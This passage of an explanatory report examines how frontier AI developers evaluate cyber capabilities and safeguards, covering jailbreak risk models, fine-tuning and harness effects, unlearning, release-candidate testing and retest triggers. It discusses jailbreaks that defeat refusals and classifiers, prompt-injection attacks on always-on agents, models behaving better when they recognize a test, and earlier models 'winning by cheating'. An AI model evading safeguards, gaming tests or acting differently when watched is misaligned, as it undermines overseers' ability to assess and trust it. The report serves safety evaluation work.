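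Suppose, in another invented example, that 100 people a year attempt an attack that takes 100 requests, and anyone who gets all the answers has a 20% chance of success. Getting the answers from an unprotected model takes 20 days, and half of the attackers persist that long, so ten attacks succeed each year (100 × 0.5 × 0.2). If jailbreaking adds 40 days and 10% of the attackers persist for all 60, two attacks succeed. If one attack a year would have succeeded without the model, the safeguarded model adds one successful attack a year and the unprotected model adds nine.

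The developer releases the model only if the estimated added risk is below a set limit, and keeps the red team working after release. If the estimate approaches the limit, the developer has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. In a simulation with example values, Clymer and colleagues found that risk took three months to cross the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, so responding within a month was fast enough.

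The calculation rests on six assumptions. Clymer and colleagues concede that some are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them err on the side of caution. That would be difficult for cyberattacks:

| Assumption | How it could fail for cyberattacks |
|---|---|
| A novice needs at least two weeks to succeed | A capable agent may need only hours |
| The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly | Easier attacks may attract more people, and a published jailbreak may bring many at once |
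| Attempts are independent | Attackers share jailbreaks and exploits |
| The model affects risk only by changing how long an attack takes | It could also increase the damage from each attack |
| Safeguards don't change which requests attackers make, or their order | Attackers can send the blocked steps to another model |
| Attackers gain nothing from extra answers beyond a fixed number per day | Agents often get further with more tokens |

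The two-week minimum is the hardest to defend. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to break into the Zero Energy range, with its cyber safeguards off and no human defenders on the network. If a jailbroken model could work that fast against a real target, a one-month response would come too late. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their method is hard to justify when a few requests can cause great harm, and they leave fast-moving threats to future work. OpenAI runs a round-the-clock program to respond to new jailbreaks, but it helps less when an attacker keeps a jailbreak secret.

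The safety case also covers only novices, whom it defines as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. It excludes harm the model might cause by itself, on the grounds that such harm couldn't be large-scale. A developer couldn't make that argument for a model it rates Critical, because such a model can find and exploit serious flaws without human help.

Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, so there is little reason to trust the final number. The method is more useful for showing how much the result depends on each assumption. In the invented example, a shared universal jailbreak that removed the 40-day delay would raise the total from two successful attacks a year back to ten, even if the model had not changed.

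## How later training and tools change cyber capability

A test score describes one checkpoint with one set of tools. Developers keep training models after testing them and build specialized versions for particular customers. Developers and users also connect existing models to new software. Any of these changes can make an old score too low, and some change the score without changing what the model can do.

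### Ability and willingness

A model's score depends on how often it attempts a task and how often it then succeeds:

score = share of tasks attempted × success rate on attempted tasks

Suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 exploit-writing tasks and solves 30 of the other 50. Its developer then trains it to stop refusing. If the model solves the tasks it used to refuse at the same rate, its score doubles from 30% to 60%, although it has learned nothing new about security. Safety training can likewise halve a score even though anyone with a jailbreak can still use the model's full skill.

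To tell whether a change in performance comes from ability or willingness, a developer can make helpful-only versions of the old and new checkpoints and give them the same tasks, tools and budget. If the new version still does better, its ability has probably improved. If the gap appears only between the ordinary versions, the change is mostly in willingness. An evaluator without helpful-only versions can count refusals and compare the two models on the tasks that both attempted. This is less reliable because a model can hold back without openly refusing, for example by writing an exploit that doesn't quite work.

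The comparison is cleanest if both versions come from the same base model, because differences in pretraining then can't explain the gap. Few published results meet all these conditions.

### Reinforcement learning on code and agent tasks

Reinforcement learning can raise cyber ability even when none of the training tasks involve security. When a model learns to repair software, it practices reading large codebases, running tools, testing guesses and recovering from mistakes, which are skills an attacker also needs.

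Security tasks are also well suited to this kind of training. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) notes that a successful attack usually produces clear proof, such as unauthorized access or a hidden piece of text. A program can therefore grade thousands of attempts without human help.

In a common method called group relative policy optimization, the model attempts the same task several times, and the training program compares each attempt with the rest of the group:

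advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If one attempt in eight succeeds and earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0, the success has an advantage of about 2.6 and each failure about −0.4. Training then makes the choices in the successful attempt more likely. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. *Mastermind* (2026), a system that learns to reproduce known software flaws, gives partial credit for milestones, so it can still learn from a failed attempt that got further than the others.

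The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a small security model trained with reinforcement learning on a mix of security problems, mathematics and instruction-following exercises. The model improved most on security tasks that require long analysis, with minor losses on other tasks. This is fairly direct evidence that reinforcement learning can improve security reasoning, but the tasks involved analysis rather than attacks, and the result may not hold for much larger models.

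A larger jump came with Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model released in July. Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026) that it did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks. It had also avoided such training for the previous model, Opus 4.8, according to *Introducing Claude Opus 5*. Anthropic attributes the improvement to greater general ability.

| Test, with production safeguards off | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
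|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Firefox 147: complete exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with at least some success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| CyScenarioBench: nine long attack scenarios | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

In the Firefox test, a model receives known crashes in the browser's JavaScript engine and tries to turn them into exploits. In the OSS-Fuzz test, it tries to find new flaws in open-source programs and then exploit them.

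Opus 4.8's trained refusals might have lowered some of its scores, since turning off production safeguards does not remove them. But they are unlikely to explain most of the difference. On ExploitBench, Opus 4.8 averaged 5.56 of the 16 signs of progress, so it was clearly working on the tasks, while Opus 5 averaged 10.14. In those runs, the harness prompted a model to continue if it stopped early. Without those prompts, Opus 5 still averaged 9.62, so stopping early had little effect on its average.

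The gains were uneven, with Opus 5 nearly matching Mythos 5 at finding flaws but doing much worse at exploiting them. Opus 5's lack of security training may have contributed to this gap, but the two models could differ in many other ways. An early checkpoint of Opus 5 completed the AI Security Institute's 32-step corporate cyber range in 8 of 10 attempts, which the institute considered comparable to Mythos 5. Developers therefore still need to test a model's cyber capabilities even if they left security out of its training.

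Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 may also differ in their pretraining, so comparing their scores can't show the effect of later training alone. Claude Mythos Preview allows a closer comparison, because AISI tested two checkpoints of the same model. The success rate on the corporate range rose from 3 in 10 with the earlier checkpoint to 6 in 10 with the later one. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* concludes that a notable jump in capability doesn't always require a new model release.

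Ten attempts are too few to measure the size of that jump. If both checkpoints had the same true success rate of 45% on the corporate range, a gap of at least three successes would appear about a quarter of the time. The later checkpoint's success on the industrial range makes a real improvement more likely, but AISI does not explain what changed between the checkpoints. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, Anthropic gave its partners the newer checkpoint, so the April scores probably understated what those partners could do.

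A model can change in this way without getting a new name. In August 2026 OpenAI put new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna into ChatGPT, while its coding agent, Codex, kept the July versions under the same names. OpenAI also warns that the scores for older models in Astra's system card may come from later versions than the ones it first released.

### OpenAI's rise from 27% to 76%

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that its models' performance on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November.

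Post-training may have produced much of this rise, but the two scores can't show how much. GPT-5 was a general-purpose model, whereas OpenAI described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as focused on coding and did not intend it for general chat, so the comparison is partly between two kinds of model. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI also linked its recent gains to models that could work on their own for longer, which makes brute-force attacks more practical. Both training and agent software that lets a model continue working can make it more persistent.

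The 27% was probably also a poor guide to what GPT-5 could do. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered GPT-5 in elite live hacking competitions. In one of the year's hardest events, it finished 25th, ahead of 93% of the human competitors and just behind the team ranked third in the world. The challenges differed from OpenAI's, so the results aren't directly comparable. But given how well GPT-5 did in the competition, OpenAI's test and its setup were probably part of the reason it scored only 27%.

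The rise is now mainly of historical interest. By spring 2026, Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks in AISI's set of self-contained cyber challenges on every attempt. Anthropic has since dropped CyberGym because the best models score close to the maximum on it.

### Fine-tuning for security work

Wei and colleagues measured how much a model could improve by training on its own successful attacks. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, which anyone can download and modify, and 90 challenges from a hacking contest for high-school students. They set aside 36 challenges for the final test and let the model attempt the other 54. They then fine-tuned it on the records of its 33 successful attempts, without human solutions or help from a stronger model.

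After five passes through this tiny set of examples, the model did better than the original on the 36 challenges it had not seen. Ten passes raised its success rate on a single attempt at the practice challenges but made its attempts more alike, so extra tries helped less. For example, suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of ten tasks on any attempt. After further training, it always solves six of them and never solves the other four. Its score on one attempt rises from 50% to 60%, but its score over ten attempts falls from almost 100% to 60%. An evaluator who allowed only one attempt would report an improvement, even though the older model would be more useful to an attacker who could retry.

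Companies also fine-tune models for approved defenders. OpenAI released two versions of GPT-5.5-Cyber. According to *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026), OpenAI trained the first, a preview, mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be significantly more capable. One of OpenAI's examples was a request to run a known exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5 with vetted access offered defensive help instead, while GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote the attack and ran it successfully on a local test service.

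The full version followed in June. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) describes it as more permissive and more capable, and it outscored GPT-5.5 on three benchmarks. OpenAI does not give refusal counts for these runs, so some of the full version's lead could come from refusing fewer tasks. The last column below shows how many tasks GPT-5.5 would have had to refuse for refusals to explain the entire gap, assuming it would have solved those tasks as often as the ones it attempted.

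| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Refusals needed to explain the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 81.8% | 85.6% | 4% |
| SEC-bench Pro | 63.1% | 69.8% | 10% |
| ExploitGym | 25.95% | 39.5% | 34% |

A 4% refusal rate would be unsurprising and could explain the CyberGym result, so that result is weak evidence of greater skill. Refusals would have to be very common to explain the ExploitGym result, so some gain in ability is more likely there. But models often refuse to write working exploits, which ExploitGym requires, so only testing a helpful-only version of GPT-5.5 could show how much of the gain came from greater ability.

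GPT-5.6-Cyber is a better case because OpenAI built it from GPT-5.6 Sol and published several comparisons between them. The change in willingness was enormous: GPT-5.6-Cyber completes nearly all of OpenAI's advanced cyber requests, while Sol refuses nearly all of them. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%. The changes in ability were mixed:

| Task | Which did better? |
|---|---|
| Turning known flaws into exploits (ExploitGym) | GPT-5.6-Cyber |
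| Finding new flaws and judging their severity | GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Finding flaws and writing detailed reports | Sol |
| Exploiting browser-engine flaws within 300 turns (ExploitBench) | Sol |

GPT-5.6-Cyber rarely refuses, yet it did not beat Sol on every one of the four benchmarks, so refusals were probably not the main limit on Sol's scores. OpenAI thinks GPT-5.6-Cyber lost points on reports because some were shorter and less detailed. On ExploitBench, the gap between the two models narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600 turns. GPT-5.6-Cyber also tends to reason at greater length, which may have helped it on some tasks and used up its limited turns on others.

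OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber found more than 400 flaws in a popular operating-system kernel that could let an attacker gain extra privileges. OpenAI gives no figure for Sol on the same search, so the total doesn't show how much the specialized training added. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6-Cyber separately before release and concluded that, like Sol, it reached the High threshold but not Critical.

### New agent software, tools and memory

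An old checkpoint can become more dangerous without further training. In experiments by Wei and colleagues, the cheapest large gain came from changing the instructions. After each failed attempt, the model reviewed its mistakes, rewrote its own prompt and tried again. With a budget of eight hours on one H100 chip, costing less than $36, this kind of improvement raised the success rate from 58% to at least 81%, a relative gain of more than 40%.

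That comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the baseline allowed one attempt while the improved agent could try repeatedly, and repetition alone would have produced some of the gain. However, rewriting the prompt after each failure worked better than repeating the original, so a test that only repeats the same prompt can still miss what a model could achieve.

The same model could also redesign its own workflow, the order in which it plans, reasons and uses tools. Wei and colleagues asked it to propose new workflows, tested them on the practice challenges and fed the scores back to it. It found better workflows than the original, though results varied a lot between proposals.

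Rewriting prompts after each failure works best on a private copy of a program, because the attacker can reset it. Fine-tuning and workflow redesign happen before the attack, so they can also help against a live target, where the attacker may get only one chance. They take more work at the start, because the attacker has to build practice tasks and test many versions.

Memory matters more as attacks get longer. When Wei and colleagues raised the limit on an agent's interactions with the target, it solved more challenges, but each increase helped less than the one before. Sometimes the agent kept repeating the same command. Long runs could also fill the context window, the most text a model can consider at once. Agent software that removes or condenses old text can therefore let the same model work for longer.

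*Mastermind* separates strategy from execution. The system collects records of earlier runs, and its planner learns to propose different strategies, while the weights of the model that carries them out stay fixed. A developer that retested only when those weights changed would miss any improvement from the planner.

Elaborate software doesn't always help. In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) built several specialized agents for 30 web-hacking challenges and compared them with Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent. Claude Code solved 19, about as many as the specialized agents, and all the agents struggled with the same kinds of challenge. Booz Allen, however, found that an inexpensive harness could close much of the gap between models. Both findings can be true if better software helps a lot when the original setup is poor, but the model's own abilities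 limit further gains once the setup is good.

Access to the target can matter as much as the harness. According to The Decoder, the security company XBOW found that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, or 55% fewer when it also had the source code. The model's results fell more when it lost access to the running software than when it lost the source code, even on benchmarks where the flaw was entirely in the code. An evaluator who gave the model only source code would therefore underestimate what it could do against software it could also run.

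To find out whether a model or its tools improved, a developer can test both models with both sets of tools. Suppose the results are:

| | Old tools | New tools |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30% | 50% |
| New model | 45% | 75% |

The total rise is 45 percentage points. Changing only the model adds 15 points, and changing only the tools adds 20. The other 10 appear only when the developer changes both, so no single percentage describes how much of the rise came from training. A developer that tested only the old model with the old tools and the new model with the new tools, as often happens when companies compare product releases, couldn't separate these effects.

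AISI avoids part of this problem by using the same simple agent software and limit of 2.5 million tokens per task when it measures trends. In February 2026, it estimated from these tests that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, faster than its previous estimate of eight months. AISI acknowledges that this setup understates what models can do. A fixed setup is useful for comparing models, but a developer checking whether a model has reached a capability threshold needs the best tools available at the time.

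### What safety training does to ability

Safety training can sharply reduce harmful answers while leaving most of the underlying skill in place. For example, OpenAI's best jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol got past the model's refusals and barely lowered its CyberGym score. Sol also did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on ExploitBench, even though Sol refuses nearly all of OpenAI's advanced requests.

Astra is more resistant to jailbreaks and much better at hacking than Sol, so stronger refusals don't prevent a rise in ability. The comparison is weaker evidence about how safety training itself affects hacking ability, because OpenAI changed much else between the two models. Astra might have been even more capable without that training.

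Astra refuses more dual-use requests from restricted accounts, so two users can get very different scores from the same weights. The difference comes entirely from these refusals, and an attacker who moved from a restricted account to an ordinary one would regain some of the help.

Safety training and ability are sometimes harder to separate. Training against unauthorized actions may lower a score if the older model sometimes won by cheating. Astra's clean record in OpenAI's honeypot test, for example, doesn't mean that it can't attack the planted targets, and a malicious user might ask for such attacks directly. To measure that skill, an evaluator would have to allow attacks on those targets under the task's rules.

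Training a model to stop refusing may also change its skills, as the mixed biology results of Astra's helpful-only version suggest. Even a comparison with a helpful-only model may therefore not fully separate a model's willingness to help from its ability.

### Reducing cyber ability on purpose

Anthropic tried to reduce Claude Opus 4.7's cyber ability during training without reducing its other abilities as much. When it released the model in April 2026, the company said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", ITPro reports.

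Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% on CyberGym, slightly below Opus 4.6 at 73.8% and well below Mythos Preview at 83.1%. The effort to reduce its cyber capability may have achieved little, or it may have canceled out a gain from its other training. To tell which, Anthropic would need to compare two versions from the same checkpoint, trained with and without the reduction. CyberGym also mainly tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws, so the score is weak evidence about more advanced exploits.

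Anthropic did not deliberately train Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 on cyber tasks, but Opus 5 still became much better at finding and exploiting flaws. This is a problem for any attempt to limit cyber ability by removing knowledge. Even if a developer filters out exploit tutorials, it can't remove the ability to read code, test ideas and use a debugger without making the model a worse programmer. A model with web access can also look up some of the facts it lacks.

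Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. Clymer and colleagues report that people can get around current methods, and a low score right after unlearning doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, because the model may only have become less likely to use it. An evaluator can check by fine-tuning the model briefly on a few security tasks, then testing it on different ones. If the score quickly returns to its old level, the unlearning probably suppressed the knowledge without removing it. The evaluator should also give the same fine-tuning to a control model that never had the knowledge, because a quick improvement could come from learning something new.

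In the experiment by Wei and colleagues, training on just 33 examples improved an open model's hacking. That model had not gone through unlearning, so the result is only indirect evidence about whether unlearning lasts. Still, it suggests that if an attacker could obtain a model's weights, the developer should measure the model's ability again after retraining it on a similarly small amount of data. If the attacker could reach the model only through the developer's service, it is more important to test with web access, good agent software and any fine-tuning the service allows.

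## Testing the release candidate close to deployment

Later training and new tools can change what a model can do, so a developer also needs test results for its release candidate. A late test is good evidence about the product only if the tester uses the same system customers will get, and the two can differ in many settings even when the weights are identical.

### What has to match the product

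| Setting | How a mismatch can mislead |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Later training may add skill or weaken refusals. Claude Mythos Preview's later checkpoint finished AISI's corporate range twice as often as the earlier one |
| System prompt (standing instructions to the model) | OpenAI found that its production instructions and agent software can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack the infrastructure around it |
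| Tools | A model tested offline can't look up documentation that a customer's agent could find |
| Reasoning effort | A low setting can hide ability that customers get from a higher one |
| Safeguard settings | With the classifiers off, a test covers only the trained refusals. With them on, they can hide a failure of those refusals |
| Access tier | Astra completes 2.4% of proof-of-concept exploit tasks by default and 92% with Daybreak Blue |

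How closely a test should match the deployed product depends on what it measures. To measure maximum capability, the tester should use the release candidate's checkpoint, remove the safeguards and supply the best tools available. The AI Security Institute did this on its Zero Energy range and warns that the results don't reflect public deployment, where safeguards are on. To measure the safeguards, the tester should copy the product as closely as possible, because a small change to a prompt or a blocking threshold can change how much harmful help gets through.

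A model is rarely released in just one product. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists ChatGPT Work, Codex and the API, which lets outside developers build the models into their own software with their own system prompts and tools. A hypothetical release with three products, three access levels and four reasoning settings would have 36 combinations, too many to test each at length. A tester can start with the combination that has the most tools and the fewest safeguards, because if attackers gain little from that one, they will probably gain little from the others.

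This shortcut fails when a safeguard works in one product but not in another, as with Astra's monitor for harmful actions. Each product therefore needs at least a short safeguard test of its own.

A realistic setup also gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested. A model that behaves better when it recognizes a test will get a score that overstates how well it behaves in deployment. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), reports that OpenAI saw more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Using the real prompt and tools helps, but the model may still recognize a test if the task is odd.

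### From a frozen candidate to a decision

The developer first freezes the candidate, making no further changes and recording the exact weights, system prompts, tools, classifier versions and blocking thresholds. Without this record, nobody can check whether the tested version is the one customers received. Some developers compress a model to make it cheaper to run. Compression can change the model's behavior even without further training, so the frozen version should be the one that will run on the production servers.

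The developer then reruns the tests most likely to reveal a change. If an earlier checkpoint has already mastered a benchmark, as Astra mastered ExploitBench, rerunning it is a poor way to find new ability, though it could still reveal a loss of skill. To test safeguards, the tester can replay old jailbreaks to see whether training has reopened a weakness, and then search for new jailbreaks.

Comparing the new scores with the old ones takes some statistics. Suppose an earlier checkpoint solved 42 of 100 tasks and the candidate solves 50. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is

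√(0.42 × 0.58 / 100 + 0.50 × 0.50 / 100) ≈ 0.07

or 7 percentage points, almost as large as the gap itself. Two equally skilled models would differ by at least 8 points about a quarter of the time. On a benchmark with 869 tasks, like ExploitGym, the standard error would be about 2.4 points, and an 8-point gap would be hard to blame on chance.

A tester can also learn more from the same 100 tasks by comparing the candidate's result on each task with the earlier checkpoint's. Suppose the candidate solved 12 tasks that the checkpoint had failed, and failed 4 that it had solved. If the two were equally skilled, a split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time.

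The comparison also requires the same test, and tests with the same name can differ. OpenAI reported in June that GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% on ExploitGym. Its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, scored 32.1%, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). The newer model may be worse at this benchmark, but the test may also have changed. OpenAI has used versions of ExploitGym with different numbers of tasks, and it ran the one for Astra offline. The safest way to compare two checkpoints is to rerun the old one alongside the new one.

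If a real difference remains, the developer has to find its cause, which could be new ability, a change in refusals or a mistake in the setup. OpenAI misconfigured its evaluation of Astra on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, and corrected the scores on September 22, 19 days after releasing the model. A similar mistake in a cyber test could go unnoticed until after release.

People may be tempted to explain away a bad result when a launch date is near. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers write down their scoring criteria and analysis plan before an assessment begins, which makes the criteria harder to change afterwards. Most frontier developers also keep the assessment team separate from the team that builds the model.

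Every repair creates a new candidate, and the kind of repair determines how much the developer has to retest. If the repair only changes a classifier's blocking threshold, the capability scores measured without safeguards still hold, and the developer needs to retest only the full system and how often it blocks legitimate work. If the repair involves further training, even just to make the model refuse more, the developer should test both capabilities and refusals again. It should also retest the classifiers that read the model's activations, because training can change those activations. The developer can then release the candidate, limit who gets it, or postpone the launch and repeat the process.

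### A biology case: GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) dates each step of an assessment done close to deployment. The assessment covers biological misuse, but the same procedure applies to cyber capabilities.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| October 26 | SecureBio received access | – |
| October 30 | SecureBio delivered preliminary findings | 4 |
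| November 6 | OpenAI supplied updated launch candidates | 7 |
| November 13 | SecureBio delivered its final report | 7 |
| November 17 | OpenAI released the model | 4 |

SecureBio tested several variants of the same checkpoint. One kept its trained refusals but had its biology classifiers turned off, a "railfree" variant had neither safeguard, and others had the full production safeguards.

In one test, an agent is asked to get around the screening that companies use to catch orders for dangerous DNA. With the classifiers off, the early variant refused 2.1% of these requests, while pre-release checkpoints of earlier models refused all of them. Sometimes it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping. SecureBio points out that a user could still apply that help to a harmful sequence.

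The model's ability had barely changed, so a developer that repeated only its capability tests would have had no reason to worry. The railfree variant scored 69.8% on the same test, compared with 72.8% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra was about three points better than its predecessor on a virology test and worse on two other biology tests.

Testing only the finished product would also have missed the problem, because the variants with production safeguards refused every request throughout testing. Their classifiers blocked the requests even though the model itself had almost stopped refusing. This would have mattered if someone got past the classifiers with a jailbreak, or if OpenAI had turned them off for trusted users. SecureBio found the weakness because it could switch off one layer of safeguards at a time and compare the results with those of earlier models.

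After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused 100% of the requests with the classifiers off. This is strong evidence that OpenAI fixed the behavior SecureBio had found, but weaker evidence that the variant would refuse other dangerous requests, because the retest used the same benchmark. A new set of similar requests would have been a harder test.

OpenAI also made a late change to GPT-6.2 that may have affected cyber requests. According to Mowshowitz, the company saw that GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol had become less resistant to jailbreaks, so it adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse, but this only partly fixed the problem. OpenAI rates both models Critical for cybersecurity. If they now refuse a wider range of requests, attackers have fewer they can use, but a jailbreak that defeats the refusals altogether may work as well as before,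 and the models may block more of defenders' work.

### How much time a late test needs

Testing later gives results that better describe the product but leaves the developer less time to act on them. The Frontier Model Forum estimated in 2025 that developers could compare a new model with older ones on mostly automated benchmarks within days. That is often enough for a model that is only slightly better. For models near a threshold, it estimated that testing would take up to a couple of weeks from when the testers receive the candidate. This includes automated and manual tests, expert review and sometimes better elicitation, but not the simulation of a whole attack.

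SecureBio's more recent assessment took 18 days from first access to final report, including a week's wait for the repaired version. How long a cyber assessment takes depends partly on how long each attack runs. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours. Twelve runs of that length would take about three weeks if run one after another, but about two days if run in parallel. More computing power can therefore shorten the testing, but experts still need time to confirm that an exploit works and to understand why a score changed.

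Suppose an assessment takes two weeks, and a repair and a retest take one week each. The developer then has to freeze its candidate four weeks before launch to fit in one repair. If it freezes the candidate one week before launch, it can still run benchmarks, but a serious finding would force it to delay the release or launch with a known problem.

A developer can ease this trade-off by doing the slow expert work on a nearly finished checkpoint, then running a shorter comparison to check only that the final version is not much more capable or less well protected. This works if little changes between the two. If the last weeks include a large reinforcement learning run, the early assessment may describe a substantially weaker model than the final one.

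The Forum says developers can also install safeguards strong enough for any plausible test result and continue testing during a limited release. OpenAI continued testing GPT-5.6 during a limited preview, which it offered to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request. OpenAI rated the three GPT-5.6 models High for cybersecurity at the start of the preview and kept that rating in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated July 9.

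A limited release is relatively safe if the main worry is misuse by people with few resources, since they don't have access yet. The developer can also withdraw the model or tighten its limits. But it can't recall an exploit that the model has already written, and the Forum cautions that being able to reverse a release helps mostly with harms that grow gradually. A preview without incidents is also weak evidence that the safeguards will hold, because trusted partners have little reason to attack them.

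### Disclosing which version was tested

Outsiders usually have to take a developer's word that it tested the version it released. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared disclosures from eight companies and noted that four had run their final safety evaluations on the released version: Anthropic for Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI for GPT-5, xAI for Grok-4 and the Chinese company Z.ai for GLM-4.6. It did not note this for Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba, though they may have tested the released version without saying so.

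Newer models have replaced these, so the comparison is now mainly of historical interest. It also leaves some doubt about cyber tests. The notes refer to safety evaluations in general, but they appear among the entries on biological and chemical risk. A company that runs its "final rounds" on the released model may also publish other scores from older checkpoints.

A more useful disclosure would list the checkpoint, date, safeguards, tools and reasoning effort for each score. SecureBio comes close for GPT-6.2 Astra by dating its access and labeling its results by variant. But it finished testing four days before the release, and only OpenAI can confirm that nothing changed in between. A developer could make this easier to check by publishing a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short code that changes if the weights do. An outside evaluator would need access to the weights to verify the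 hash, and someone would still have to check the prompts and classifiers separately.

### Models and products added after launch

A system card can also become out of date as a company adds products. OpenAI published the system card for Astra on September 3 and has since added related models and products, covering some in the same card and others in separate documents.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI documented | How far Astra's original cyber results apply |
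|---|---|---|
| September 22 | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Only as a point of comparison, because these are different models |
| September 29 | Dots, always-on agents that run on Astra | They are a guide to the agents' skill, but the safeguards need testing in the new product |
| October 7 | Updated versions of GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Only as a point of comparison |
| October 26 | GPT-6.1 Terra | Only as a point of comparison |
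| November 5 | GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra tuned for security work | They are a rough minimum for ability and say little about refusals |

The Frontier Model Forum describes two ways a developer can use an older model's results to argue that a new model is safe. The developer can show that the new model is less capable across the board than one it has already judged safe without safeguards. Or it can show that the new model is about as capable as one that safeguards have made safe, and that the new model will have similar protection. Astra needs safeguards, so only the second argument could work for models related to it, and that argument requires evidence that the safeguards work as well on the new model.

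OpenAI did run new tests on these models. Its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published with the October update, covers multi-turn jailbreaks and whether the models obey restrictions. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes the honeypot test for GPT-6.1 Terra.

Dots raise a different problem because they put the same model in a new product. OpenAI says they build on existing model and agent abilities, which is a reason to carry over Astra's capability scores. But an always-on agent can work for longer than most tests last, and it reads more material from strangers. In OpenAI's internal tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks that hide instructions in such material. That score is much less reassuring for a product that meets more attacks. If each attack had an independent 0.21% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 19% of the time in 100 attacks and about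 88% of the time in 1,000.

GPT-6 Cyber was trained differently from Astra. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as finding exploitable flaws while staying within the limits researchers set. It scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, according to Bot Mutiny. Astra scored 42.4%, according to Android Central's September article *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. If both scores come from the same version of the test, Astra's refusals on about 13% of the tasks could explain the whole gap, so the extra training may have added little skill.

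Bot Mutiny also reports that GPT-6 Cyber developed working exploits for 948 Linux flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same harness. Much of this gain could come from Astra, which was already far ahead of Sol. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber its own system card and rated it Critical, the same as Astra. OpenAI initially limited access to selected customers in Daybreak Red.

OpenAI published safety information about a new or changed model or product seven times in 75 days, or about once every 12 or 13 days, counting Astra's original card and the GPT-6.2 card of November 17. A two-week assessment of each would often still be running when the next one began. Quick comparisons with earlier models are therefore attractive, but they can miss small changes that add up. If each of five updates raises a score by 4 points, a developer that compares each update only with the previous one will see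 only 4-point gains, although the total gain is 20 points. It can avoid this by comparing every update with the last model it tested thoroughly.

Access can also widen after launch without any change to the model. Android Central reported that Astra was at first limited to defensive tasks such as reviewing code for flaws. OpenAI planned to open advanced cyber work to a group of testers and then to defenders through Daybreak Blue. OpenAI had already measured some of Astra's exploit skills with Blue's settings, so it had evidence about that configuration before most of those defenders could use it.

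## What triggers a new test under company policies and law

A company that releases something new every couple of weeks can't fully assess every change, so it needs rules for deciding which changes require a new test. Some companies write such rules into their safety policies, and the European Union and California have begun to make parts of them legal duties.

### Six kinds of trigger

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | A change that slips through |
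|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Large new training runs | Cheap improvements | An agent that learns to rewrite its own prompt after each failure |
| Elapsed time | Gradual change that nobody noticed | Anything between two test dates | A stronger checkpoint that goes into use the day after a test |
| Jump in benchmark scores | Unexpected gains, whatever their cause | Gains the benchmark can't register | A better hacker than Astra, which would also score 100% on ExploitBench |
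| New tool or product | Changes in what the developer lets a model do | Changes that users make | A customer's improved agent software |
| Safeguard failure | Weaknesses that someone has reported | Undiscovered weaknesses and gains in ability | A jailbreak that a criminal group keeps to itself |
| Planned release | New models, before the public gets them | Models that stay in-house | The research prototype mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion |

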